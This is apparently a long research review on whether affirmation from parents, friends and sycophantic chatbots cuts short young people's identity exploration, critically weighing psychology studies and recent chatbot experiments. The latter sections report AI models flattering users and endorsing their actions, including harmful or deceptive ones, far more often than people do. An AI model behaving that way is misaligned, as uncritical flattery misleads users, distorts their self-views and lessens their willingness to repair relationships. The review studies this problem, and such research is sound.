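A stable status is only a rough guide to whether a commitment fits. A few people changed their commitments entirely but kept the same status because they had explored as much or as little as before. Others may have kept a commitment because it had become hard to leave; by 39, 82% of the participants had children or were expecting one. The study also began too late to count people who were foreclosed at 15 and started exploring before 25.

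Larsson and colleagues then compared how the 15 people who stayed in foreclosure and the 22 who stayed in identity achievement developed between ages 33 and 39. They rated commitments as having become more closely connected with how the person saw themselves in 16 of the 22 achieved people (73%) and 6 of the 15 foreclosed people (40%), and less closely connected in one achieved person and three foreclosed people. The stories people told about their lives became more coherent in 45% of the achieved group and 27% of the foreclosed group.

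These differences are the most direct evidence here that lasting foreclosure limits later development, but the evidence is weak. With so few people, chance could explain the gap between 73% and 40% (an exact test gives p = .09). Two raters working separately agreed poorly about who had deepened their commitments, and the team settled the ratings by discussion. The ratings also favoured people who reflected on their choices, much the same quality that had placed people in the achievement group.

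A choice can also come to fit after someone has made it. One of the 37, Markus, said at 33 that his career in real estate was "all a big coincidence". At 39 he explained that it suited him because he was good with space and liked numbers. He may have discovered a real match, grown into the work or found reasons for what he was already doing. If people often adapt to their commitments like this, ending exploration early does less harm than it seems. But adapting would also make any harm hard to detect, because people would report that their choice suited them even if another would have suited them better.

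Affirmation could lead someone who is exploring to end their search, which would appear as a move out of moratorium. It could also turn temporary foreclosure into firm foreclosure by reassuring someone who was about to start asking questions. For example, a teenager who has always assumed they will join the family business might mention a first doubt to a chatbot, hear that the business sounds perfect for them, and think no more about it. Their status wouldn't change, so researchers would count them as stable unless they knew how many similar teenagers normally start exploring.

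### What foreclosure caused by affirmation would look like

Long-term studies rarely measure how other people respond to someone's identity. *Educational identity statuses*, which covers the move from school to higher education, measures the quality of relationships with parents and friends. But a good relationship can involve plenty of disagreement, so its quality is a poor measure of how much parents and friends affirm someone's identity.

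In a clearer test, researchers would recruit young people who were still comparing options and randomly assign them to one of two chatbots. One would endorse whichever option the person seemed to favour, and the other would be just as warm but wouldn't take sides. Researchers would measure exploration and commitment in both groups every few days at first, and would keep following them for several years.

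| Result in the endorsed group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Less exploration in breadth, stronger commitment, and commitments that later fit worse or break more often | Affirmation caused harmful foreclosure |
| Less exploration in breadth and stronger commitment, but commitments that fit equally well years later | Affirmation brought the choice forward without harming it |
| Less ruminative exploration, with no change in exploration in breadth | Affirmation relieved worry without ending the search |
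| Stronger commitment and more exploration in depth | Affirmation helped people move towards achievement |
| More exploration in breadth | Affirmation made people feel secure enough to explore |

Random assignment matters because people who have nearly made up their minds may go looking for approval. Endorsement would then come before commitment in the chat logs even if it had no effect. Frequent measurements would help show whether endorsement or commitment came first, but a private decision could still precede both. To detect temporary foreclosure becoming firm, the trial would also need participants who hadn't started exploring, so that researchers could check whether fewer of them started after receiving endorsement.

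Studies from before chatbots provide a baseline for foreclosure, which means committing to an identity without exploring alternatives. A rise in foreclosure since then wouldn't be enough to show that affirmation from chatbots caused it, because the pandemic and changes in the job market could also have altered how young people explore. The evidence would be stronger if the rise were concentrated in the areas of life that young people discuss with chatbots, and among those whose chatbots affirmed them most.

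A randomised trial would have to be large. Suppose that 20% of exploring teenagers normally settle within a year and that endorsement raises this to 25%. Researchers would need about 1,100 exploring teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only 16% of the Flemish sample were in moratorium, so at that rate researchers would have to screen nearly 14,000 young people.

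## How other people's responses affect identity exploration

The closest evidence on whether affirmation ends identity exploration early comes from studies of how parents, friends, researchers and online audiences respond to young people's ideas about themselves. Some of these studies suggest that disagreement encourages exploration, while others suggest that acceptance does. Other experiments suggest that people hold on to whatever view of themselves an audience has just confirmed.

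### Families planning a holiday

In the early 1980s, Harold Grotevant and Catherine Cooper asked families to plan an imaginary two-week holiday with unlimited money. Family members were likely to want different things, so the researchers could see how each responded to the others' ideas. Their 1985 paper, *Patterns of interaction in family relationships and the development of identity exploration*, covers 84 white, middle-class, two-parent families, each with an adolescent and one or two siblings.

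They coded the conversations for four qualities, which Musante (2014) describes in detail in *Individuation as an Adolescent Developmental Task*. The remarks in the table are invented examples.

| Quality | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assertion | Stating one's own view clearly | "I want to go to Spain." |
| Separateness | Expressing a difference from someone else | "I don't think we should spend it all on a beach." |
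| Permeability | Being open and responsive to others' ideas | "Spain could work. Which part?" |
| Mutuality | Showing sensitivity to and respect for others' views | "Would that be too hot for you, Mum?" |

The first two qualities make up individuality, and the other two make up connectedness. Some of the four were associated with more identity exploration and some with less, although Grotevant and Cooper had expected all four to be associated with more. The results also differed between mothers and fathers and between sons and daughters.

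According to Musante, adolescents who explored their identity more tended to express differences and be open to others' ideas. Their fathers showed respect for others' views but also disagreed with them, and their mothers scored low on permeability, which is responsiveness to others' views. Adolescents who scored low on both exploration and seeing other people's perspectives came from families that avoided disagreement and readily took up one another's ideas.

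*Conflict-Resolution Strategies and Adolescent Identity Development* (Peterson, 1989) summarises a 1983 analysis by Cooper, Grotevant and Condon that directly counted agreements and disagreements. Adolescents who explored their identity more also disagreed with their parents more often. Their fathers disagreed more often too, and their parents disagreed more with each other. Adolescents whose mothers often agreed explored less. Calm disagreements, such as "Two weeks is too long to spend driving", would also have counted.

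These are the most direct findings linking agreement at home with less exploration, but they don't show whether one causes the other. A teenager who is already exploring may make more unusual suggestions and give their parents more to disagree with. A mother may agree often because her child rarely proposes anything she would question. The 1985 study also made many comparisons among only 84 families, so some of the differences between sons and daughters could be due to chance.

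Peterson looked for a similar pattern in everyday arguments by surveying 278 pupils aged 15 to 19 at Catholic schools in Perth, Australia. About a quarter never went beyond a brief, calm discussion when they disagreed with their parents. They scored slightly higher on foreclosure than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey was a poor test, however, because this group included both pupils who avoided every disagreement and pupils who calmly told their parents they disagreed, and calm disagreement seemed to go with exploration in the holiday task.

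A family style associated with identity exploration may not make young people happier. Musante studied adoptive families and expected adolescents to have fewer emotional and behavioural problems if their relationships with their parents combined individuality and connectedness. The results didn't support this in adolescence or young adulthood.

### Being told that a choice doesn't suit you

Identity control theory offers a reason why disagreement might prompt exploration. Kerpelman, Pittman and Lamke (1997), in *Toward a Microprocess Perspective on Adolescent Identity Development*, use it to explain how everyday feedback shapes identity. The theory treats identity like a thermostat:

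1. A person has an identity standard, such as "I would make a good nurse".
2. They notice how other people seem to see them and compare this with the standard.
3. If the two match, nothing needs to change.
4. If they don't match, the person feels uneasy and may defend the standard, explore alternatives or change the standard.

On this account, affirmation can prevent exploration without persuading anyone to stop, by removing the mismatch that would have started it. The theory explains less about people who are already exploring, since they may not have a standard to compare the feedback with.

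Kerpelman and Lamke tested part of the theory in 1997 by giving women feedback that contradicted their view of their future careers. Women who were certain about their career identity changed it less than women who were uncertain. *Searching for the Self* (Anderson and Mounts, 2012) then tested whether such feedback leads people to explore their identity.

In one study, 123 American students, aged 18 or 19 on average, named the occupation that interested them most and took a career aptitude test. Three weeks later, a researcher gave each student an invented score of 45 out of 100 and said they seemed "somewhat ill-suited" to that occupation. The researcher secretly recorded the conversation that followed, then let the student choose between spending 15 minutes learning more about that career or about several others.

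The published percentages imply that 64 students chose their own career and 59 chose the others. Students who had been less certain beforehand were more likely to choose the others (r = −.34 between certainty and that choice), while more certain students argued more with the feedback (r = .45). By the end of the session, about 27 students named a different occupation as their favourite, which was also more common among those who had been less certain.

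The experiment doesn't show that the criticism caused any of this, because every student received it. Students who are less sure of a career might want to read about other careers anyway, and some would probably have changed their favourite within three weeks without any feedback. The criticism also didn't make students more anxious about their careers, although the theory predicts it would. Anderson and Mounts recommend adding a group that receives no feedback and a group that is told they are well suited to their choice. The second group would show whether affirmation reduces interest in alternatives.

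Even if the criticism had an effect, some students who seemed to be exploring may have been giving up. A student who drops physiotherapy because of an invented score has lost an option without learning anything about it. The researchers counted choosing to read more about physiotherapy as defence, but a student who did so may have been checking whether the criticism was fair, which is a kind of exploration in depth. Disagreement can therefore lead people to abandon an identity as well as explore others, especially if they are unsure and the critic sounds like an expert.

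### Acceptance and support for autonomy

The psychologist Carl Rogers argued in the 1950s that people can examine themselves more freely when someone accepts them unconditionally and doesn't judge them. He thought praise could be a threat too, since anyone who can tell you that you are good can also tell you that you are bad. So acceptance, in Rogers's sense, differs from endorsement. A therapist could accept a teenager who was considering leaving their religion without saying whether the teenager should leave.

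John Bowlby's attachment theory proposes that young children explore more confidently when they have a secure base, meaning a caregiver they can rely on and return to. *Identity Development in Late Adolescence* (Kamptner, 1988) applies this idea to teenagers, for whom trying out a belief or a career may also feel risky. In a survey of 410 American students aged 18 to 21, those who felt more secure in their families tended to have more developed identities. Greater social confidence seemed to explain part of the link.

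Kamptner's results are weak evidence about whether affirmation encourages exploration. The questionnaire measured parents' affection and approval with the same set of questions, so a student with loving but critical parents could get the same score as one with distant but approving parents. The measure of identity status used only the questions about achievement, which combines exploration with commitment. Students also answered everything at one time, and those with a settled identity may have felt more secure at home as a result.

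Other researchers study whether parents support autonomy, for example by asking for a teenager's opinion and letting them make decisions. They contrast this with psychological control, in which parents apply pressure by inducing guilt or withdrawing affection. *Rapprochement in late adolescent separation-individuation* (1990) links parental control with less successful individuation, the process of becoming a distinct person while staying connected to one's parents. Better individuation predicted more advanced identity development.

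Support isn't always associated with more exploration. Branje and colleagues describe research in which adolescents with more supportive parents explored their romantic identity more. But in a four-year study of 14- to 18-year-olds, those whose friends supported their autonomy later reconsidered their educational choices less. Psychological control had mixed links with exploration. It was associated with both avoidance and anxiety in romantic relationships, and avoidant adolescents explored their romantic identity less while anxious ones explored it more, so more exploration can be a sign of insecurity.

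Less exploration is not always a loss. Houthuys, Vermote and Vansteenkiste (2026) followed 377 Flemish families, each with an adolescent moving from school to higher education. Final-year pupils with a clearer sense of what mattered to them were more committed to their choice of study and did less ruminative exploration, which means going over the same questions without making progress. A parent who helped a teenager work out what they valued might reduce the teenager's total exploration without causing foreclosure.

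The direction of influence is also uncertain. In a study that surveyed adolescents six times between ages 13 and 18, commitment and in-depth exploration predicted better family relationships more consistently than the reverse. Parents may find it easier to be supportive when a teenager seems to know what they are doing.

There is better evidence that adults can encourage exploration without endorsing a particular identity. In the Identity Project, pupils spend eight school sessions learning about the histories of different ethnic groups and exploring their own background. Pupils who took part explored their ethnic identity more and then became clearer about it. These changes went with higher self-esteem, better grades and fewer symptoms of depression a year later. This is a rare sign that further exploration can be beneficial, though the lessons on discrimination and discussing it with classmates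 may also have helped.

### Attentive, distracted and disagreeing listeners

Most family studies compare people who grew up in very different homes. In *Inattentive Listening Undermines Self-Verification in Personal Storytelling*, Pasupathi and Rich (2005) instead asked people to tell a friend about a recent experience and varied how the friend listened during that one conversation. In the first of two experiments, they arranged for the friend to listen attentively, be distracted or disagree.

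People who described an activity to a distracted friend found it harder to keep seeing themselves as interested in it, but disagreement didn't have this effect. In the second experiment, distracted friends also made it harder for people to keep believing that an event reflected what they were usually like. A distracted friend may make the speaker wonder whether the story was worth telling, whereas a friend who disagrees has at least listened to it.

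These results give mixed support to the idea that acceptance encourages exploration. Attention helped people keep a view of themselves, so a good listener might help a tentative identity settle without endorsing it. But attentive listeners can also prompt people to think further. In research that Branje and colleagues summarise, adolescents whose friends listened actively did more to connect their experiences with who they were. The two effects are compatible, since people may need to hold an idea in mind for a while before they can examine it.

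McLean and Pasupathi found in 2011 that young adults kept the meaning they had drawn from an experience for longer if the person they told it to agreed with it. For example, a student who says that quitting a sports team taught them they need independence may still believe it months later if a friend agrees. Agreement may have helped the interpretations in the study last, but it's also possible that listeners agreed more often with convincing ones, which would have lasted anyway.

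Sugimura and colleagues (2021) identified three ways peers help each other explore their identities: making the conversation feel safe, clarifying and elaborating an idea, and finding a keyword and repeating it. Finding and repeating a keyword helped adolescents explore part of their identity but also led to tentative commitments. A word such as "introvert" can help someone connect several experiences and then become the conclusion they draw from them.

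### When an audience confirms a self-presentation

In identity-shift experiments, people present a certain trait online and then come to see themselves as having more of it. Gonzales and Hancock (2008), in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, asked students to answer questions as if they were extroverted or introverted. Some wrote their answers on a blog that others could see, and the rest wrote them in a private document. Afterwards, students who had written publicly described their own personalities as closer to the role they had played, while those who had written privately did not show the same shift.

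In *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011) added feedback that confirmed the role. Students who received this feedback shifted further towards the role. The researchers had assigned the roles, so the students hadn't chosen them to express a trait they already believed they had. This makes the experiments better evidence than any of the family studies that confirmation can change a self-view.

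The experiments don't show that confirmation ends exploration. Students rated themselves soon after playing the role, so the change may have faded by the next day, and nobody measured whether they became less interested in seeing themselves differently. Someone who feels more extroverted after writing a blog post might go to a party and learn something new about themselves. A private conversation with a chatbot provides feedback, which mattered in the 2011 experiment, but lacks the public audience that mattered in the 2008 one.

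### Children after social gender transition

Researchers disagree most openly about the effects of affirming a child's social gender transition, in which the child lives as a gender other than the one recorded at birth, usually with a different name, pronouns and clothes. *Gender Identity 5 Years After Social Transition* (Olson et al., 2022) followed 317 children in the United States and Canada. About five years after transitioning, 94% identified as transgender boys or girls, 3.5% as nonbinary and 2.5% as cisgender (the gender recorded at birth). Supporters of early transition see this as evidence that most of the children had understood their identity correctly. Critics reply that the families were volunteers who supported the transition, that many participants were still young, and that transition itself could have made the identity harder to reconsider.

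The Cass Review (2024), an independent review of children's gender services in England, found no clear evidence that social transition in childhood improves or harms mental health. It suggested that social transition might change how a child's gender identity develops, and advised particular caution before puberty. It reported that children who had socially transitioned before attending a clinic were more likely to go on to medical treatment, but acknowledged that the transition might not be the cause. McNamara and colleagues (2024) argued that the review made unsupported claims about gender identity and judged the evidence by standards that much of children's medicine doesn't meet. Cheung and colleagues (2024) replied that these critics had misrepresented the review's methods and role.

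These follow-ups can't settle the question for either side, because children who transition already differ from those who don't. Rae, Olson and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Early-Childhood Gender Transitions*, studied 85 gender-nonconforming children who had not transitioned. Those who identified more strongly with another gender at the start were more likely to transition later. A high rate of continued transgender identity could therefore mean that the children most likely to continue were the ones who transitioned, that transition reinforced the identity, or both. The same problem affects the link with medical treatment. A fair comparison would need children who were equally certain beforehand but transitioned or didn't for reasons unrelated to their identity. Comparing children whose parents have different attitudes probably wouldn't solve this, since those attitudes also affect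 a child's well-being and willingness to talk about gender. Transition also changes how classmates, teachers and relatives treat a child every day, so even a clear result wouldn't show the effect of an affirming conversation.

### Separating warmth from agreement

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies may come from confusing how warmly someone treats a person with how much they agree with the person's ideas. *Maternal and peer attachment, identity formation, and non-suicidal self-injury* cites research in which adolescents who communicated well with their mothers explored alternatives more. In the holiday study, adolescents whose mothers often agreed with others explored less. Both findings can be true because a mother can be easy to talk to and still say she disagrees.

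*Longitudinal Assessment of Autonomy and Relatedness in Adolescent-Family Interactions* (Allen, Hauser and colleagues, 1994) comes closest to testing the combination of challenge and support over time. The researchers observed 14-year-olds and their two parents discussing questions they had answered differently. They measured the adolescents' self-esteem and ego development (roughly, how maturely a person understands themselves and other people) then and again at 16. Both increased more when fathers challenged the adolescent, but only if the fathers otherwise supported the adolescent's independence and their relationship with the adolescent.

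This fits the idea that young people benefit from being challenged by someone they feel secure with. But Allen and colleagues measured challenges to the adolescent's autonomy and to the relationship, not disagreement with an idea. A father who says "You're too young to decide that" has challenged his daughter's autonomy, while one who says "I think you'd be bored as an accountant" has disagreed with her. They also didn't measure exploration as an outcome. Fathers may also find it easier to challenge a child who is already maturing quickly.

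*Adolescents' affective and neural responses to parental praise and criticism* distinguishes more finely between a parent's warmth, whether a comment is praise or criticism, and whether it fits the adolescent's self-view, because the researchers also measured how warm the parents were in daily life. A warm parent could still make a critical comment, and a compliment could still clash with the adolescent's self-view. But the outcome was mood, which is a poor guide to exploration because a comment may get someone thinking whether it stings or makes them feel safe.

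Pasupathi and Rich's first experiment separated attention from agreement by including a friend who listened and disagreed. No friend listened attentively while deliberately staying neutral, so the experiment can't show what endorsement adds to being heard. A fuller experiment would vary warmth and position independently, as in this table, where a student has said "I think I'm meant to be a teacher".

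| | Warm | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees** | "I'm so glad you told me. I think you are, too." | "Yes, teaching would suit you." |
| **Disagrees** | "I'm so glad you told me. I can't quite see you as a teacher, though." | "No, teaching wouldn't suit you." |
| **Takes no position** | "I'm so glad you told me. What draws you to it?" | "What draws you to it?" |

The comparison among the three warm replies matters most for chatbots, because a developer could keep a chatbot friendly while changing how often it endorses what users say about themselves. If students explored equally after all three, endorsement would be harmless to their exploration. If they explored less only after the warm agreement, the endorsement would be the problem, and making the chatbot colder would not fix it.

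Unlike the others, the replies in the bottom row also ask a question, which may prompt exploration whether or not the listener takes a position. "I think you'd make a good teacher. What else have you considered?" combines endorsement with an invitation to keep looking. Researchers would need to test that reply too before concluding that a listener must withhold their opinion to keep someone exploring.

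## Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot that affirms them or one that doesn't, which makes it easier to tell what affirmation causes than in most family studies. So far the participants have been adults, and most discussed a quarrel, a decision or a political issue rather than their identity. The results also depend heavily on whether the comparison chatbot was neutral or critical.

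### How often chatbots side with users

Cheng and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or was planning to do. They tested the models on 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all 2,000 posts.

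The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which means 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, an average gap of 48 points. On the Reddit posts, the rates were 0% for people and 51% for the models, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of prompts, is 49 points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as 49 percent more likely to affirm users, which would put their rate on the advice requests at 58% instead of about 87%.

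These rates leave out replies that didn't explicitly take a side. A typical model took a side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to the requests for advice. The rate for people on Reddit is 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the verdict had gone against the writer.

The models' endorsements were often indirect. In an example published by Stanford (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to stem from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

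In a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng objected that friends flatter one another too and that online verdicts may not reflect how people respond in ordinary social life. In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers defend the comparison with uninvolved strangers because users often treat chatbots as neutral outsiders. They say it is an open question whether friends and relatives would agree more or less than strangers. For a teenager who talks to a chatbot instead of a best friend, the best friend is a more relevant comparison than a stranger.

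### Feeling right and making amends

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had done something that Reddit readers had condemned, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of it. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict in their own lives. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the affirmed group's average differed from the other group's on these seven-point scales.

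| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When writing to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

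The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about imagined ones and so rely less on a chatbot's opinion. Someone trying out an identity may have little experience to rely on, so the imagined conflicts could be a better guide to how sycophancy affects them, though nobody has tested this.

The first experiment in the table separated agreement from warmth. Some participants read replies in a friendly, human-like style, and others read replies that took the same position in a neutral, machine-like style. Style did not clearly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a chatbot colder without changing how often it agrees would probably not reduce sycophancy's effect on either measure.

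However, none of the replies was warm but neutral. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Someone who tells a chatbot about a tentative identity and gets a reply that expresses only interest could also read it as approval.

Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by AI rather than by a person, but it influenced them just as much. Affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, and many described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants also rated affirming replies as 9% to 15% better in quality. In the experiments that varied tone or used a live chat, they were about 13% more willing to return to the affirming chatbot.

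### Checking what makes a chatbot sycophantic

Researchers usually make a chatbot sycophantic by giving it hidden instructions, which can change more than how often it agrees. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire for checking the result. People read a conversation between a user, called A, and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot on each item from 1 to 5. The table shows average scores from 291 readers for two chatbots, one told to agree and flatter and the other told to challenge the user.

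| Part of the scale | Example item | Chatbot told to agree and flatter | Chatbot told to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | 4.46 | 2.70 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 3.93 | 3.51 |

The instructions worked, but they changed agreement, flattery and enthusiasm together, so an experiment that only compared these two chatbots couldn't show which of the three had affected users.

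Readers trusted excited chatbots more (r = .24) and obsequious ones less (r = −.26). Agreement had no link with trust, though readers saw agreeable chatbots as more empathetic (r = .34). A chatbot's popularity may therefore owe more to its enthusiasm than to its agreement. But these readers were reading someone else's conversation, and people may find flattery harder to notice when it is aimed at them.

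The researchers also had AI models fill in the questionnaire, which would make checks much cheaper. All three models' ratings distinguished the two kinds of chatbot, but showed a much larger difference in excitement than people's ratings did. GPT-4 gave the chatbots average excitement scores of 4.92 and 2.76, a gap about five times as large as the human readers'. Automated checks may therefore indicate a change in a chatbot's enthusiasm that people would barely notice.

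### Affirmation compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues' experiments can't show whether affirmation raised people's confidence or disapproval lowered it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. GPT-4o wrote the neutral chatbot's replies, and a second pass removed any validating language. Some of its experiments also included a challenging chatbot that pointed out flaws in users' reasoning.

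Affirmation had less effect on people's judgements when the sycophantic chatbot was compared with the neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a longer experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but they didn't differ reliably from those who used the neutral one.

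This weakens the claim that endorsement closes off exploration by making people more certain. Much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. The experiments measured different outcomes, though, so they don't directly contradict each other. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also had stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of either alternative, so a student who feels no surer about leaving university might still be more likely to leave.

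### Three weeks of affirming conversations

The longer experiment began with 1,364 US adults, some of whom had no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. The topics they could choose from involved doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

Users' certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, rather than spiraling upward as some formal models predict. But the chatbots didn't remember earlier conversations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a chatbot repeatedly endorses the same tentative identity.

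The clearest changes were in how people related to others. Participants preferred asking friends and family for personal advice to asking the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they didn't spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to treat satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result needs confirmation.

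The finding about effort comes from a separate experiment in which 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot about a personal problem. They then thought about discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them than those who had used the neutral one (d = 0.18). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than one from the neutral group about 55% of the time.

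They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). If this stops a young person from raising an idea with friends, they could hear fewer kinds of response, even if the chatbot doesn't change their mind about anything. But the researchers asked only about expectations and didn't check whether people went on to have the conversation.

### Feeling better than average

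In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people had brief conversations with chatbots about political issues such as gun control. Sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also became more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. Sycophantic chatbots may therefore affect how people see themselves even when the conversation is about something else.

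*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), a PsyPost article, describes how the third experiment separated validation from information. Some chatbots gave facts supporting or opposing the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A teenager who describes themselves as a loner might therefore enjoy hearing "That makes total sense" but be influenced more by a list of reasons why solitary people thrive.

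Ordinary chatbots may also give people reasons to reconsider. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)*, people discussed decisions with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes before making their final choice. There were 1,500 participants, according to an abstract quoted by Human Progress that appears to be from the same study. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leaning, even though the models flattered them and favoured considerations that supported it. Most experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. A reply can lean towards the user's view and still mention something they hadn't considered. However, these were choices such as how much money to send someone, and people may be less open to reconsidering who they are.

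There is little evidence that the better-than-average effect lasts. Rathje and colleagues tested it after one brief conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect at the end of their three-week experiment and found no reliable difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups (d = 0.06). The sycophantic group did rate themselves slightly more favourably than specific people they knew, but this could easily be chance (p = .08). The effect may fade within days. It may also depend on the topic, since people probably feel clever more easily after discussing politics than after discussing how they neglect their sleep.

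### Self-ratings that moved towards GPT-4o

A chatbot's manner may also affect how users see themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues had 92 US adults rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 traits, chat with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and then rate themselves again. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the answers.

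In the personal group, self-ratings moved closer to GPT-4o's. Judging by the published distances, the gap on a typical trait shrank from about 21 points to about 19. The change in the impersonal group was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts (r = .25). In the personal group, 72% said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

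Participants' two ratings of themselves on a typical trait differed by about eight points in either direction, so a shift of under two points is small. Fewer than 1% of the conversational turns mentioned any of the traits, so direct comments from GPT-4o can't explain much of the shift.

Li and colleagues suggest that people pick up traits from the way a chatbot talks, as they do from other people. A simpler explanation is that people enjoy talking about themselves to an attentive listener and rate themselves more favourably afterwards. Most of the 20 traits were positive, and an AI assistant is likely to describe itself in flattering terms, so any rise in self-regard would look like a move towards GPT-4o. To rule this out, researchers could use a chatbot with less desirable traits, or have people write about the same topics without a chatbot.

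The researchers also found that participants in the personal group became more alike. They tested this by comparing every possible pair of the 46 people, which gave 1,035 data points. These aren't independent, so the result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests. If the effect is real and builds up with repeated use, millions of people talking to the same model could become slightly more similar in how they describe themselves. Li and colleagues call the shift they observed short-term and didn't test whether it lasts.

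### Which chatbot people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 adults discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for three turns each. The chatbots had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot, well above the third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%.

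People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot mentioned objectivity more often.

Feeling understood could reflect either self-verification or self-enhancement. The study would have needed people with negative self-views and a chatbot that agreed with those views to tell the two apart. Three turns may also be too short to capture more than first reactions, which favoured praise in Swann's experiments.

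Nearly half of the participants chose a chatbot that wasn't sycophantic. If people who are unsure of themselves want accurate feedback more than others do, many of them might be in this group. The experiment can't show whether they were, because it didn't measure how sure participants were of their self-views.

### Ages, self-certainty and warmth

The other experiments have the same gap. Several measured how certain participants were about a quarrel or an opinion, but not how certain they were about what they themselves were like.

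| Study | Participants | Measure closest to self-certainty | Was agreement separated from warmth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | US adults, average age 38 | How right people felt in one conflict | Yes, in one experiment with imagined conflicts |
| Rathje and colleagues | US adults | Certainty about political attitudes | No, though one experiment separated validation from facts |
| Li and colleagues | US adults aged 21 to 60, average 39 | None | No, the researchers varied only the topic |
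| Ibrahim and colleagues | US adults, with ages matched to the census in the three-week experiment | Certainty about the views discussed | Partly, since all the chatbots had the same instructions on tone |
| Rehani and colleagues | Adults reading other people's conversations | None | No, agreement and excitement rose together |

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments only partly separated validation from warmth, because people found the sycophantic chatbot more caring than the neutral one. Removing validating language probably also removed some warmth. Markant's AI experiment came closer to measuring self-certainty, but it did not measure whether self-views changed.

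No known experiment has assigned minors to a sycophantic chatbot and then measured their identity exploration and commitment. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom (2026)* is about simulated students who consult AI, not real ones. Li and colleagues warn that the effect they found may be a particular risk for minors, whose self-concepts are less stable. That is plausible, but all their participants were at least 21, and they didn't test whether people with less stable self-concepts shifted more.

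### The case for social friction

*In defense of social friction* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry's commentary on Cheng and colleagues' study, appeared in the same issue of *Science*. According to TechCentral.ie, Perry uses "social friction" to mean pushback, criticism and misunderstandings, and considers it essential for moral growth and a sense of responsibility. If something you said hurts a friend, you have to consider how it sounded to them. A chatbot that assures you the remark was fair gives you less reason to do so.

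In Cheng and colleagues' study, affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective in a conflict, and people who received them were less willing to make amends. People who feel they have talked about a problem enough with a chatbot may also miss objections that a friend would have raised. For example, a friend might tell someone exploring an identity that they always seem happiest in a crowd, which a chatbot could not have observed.

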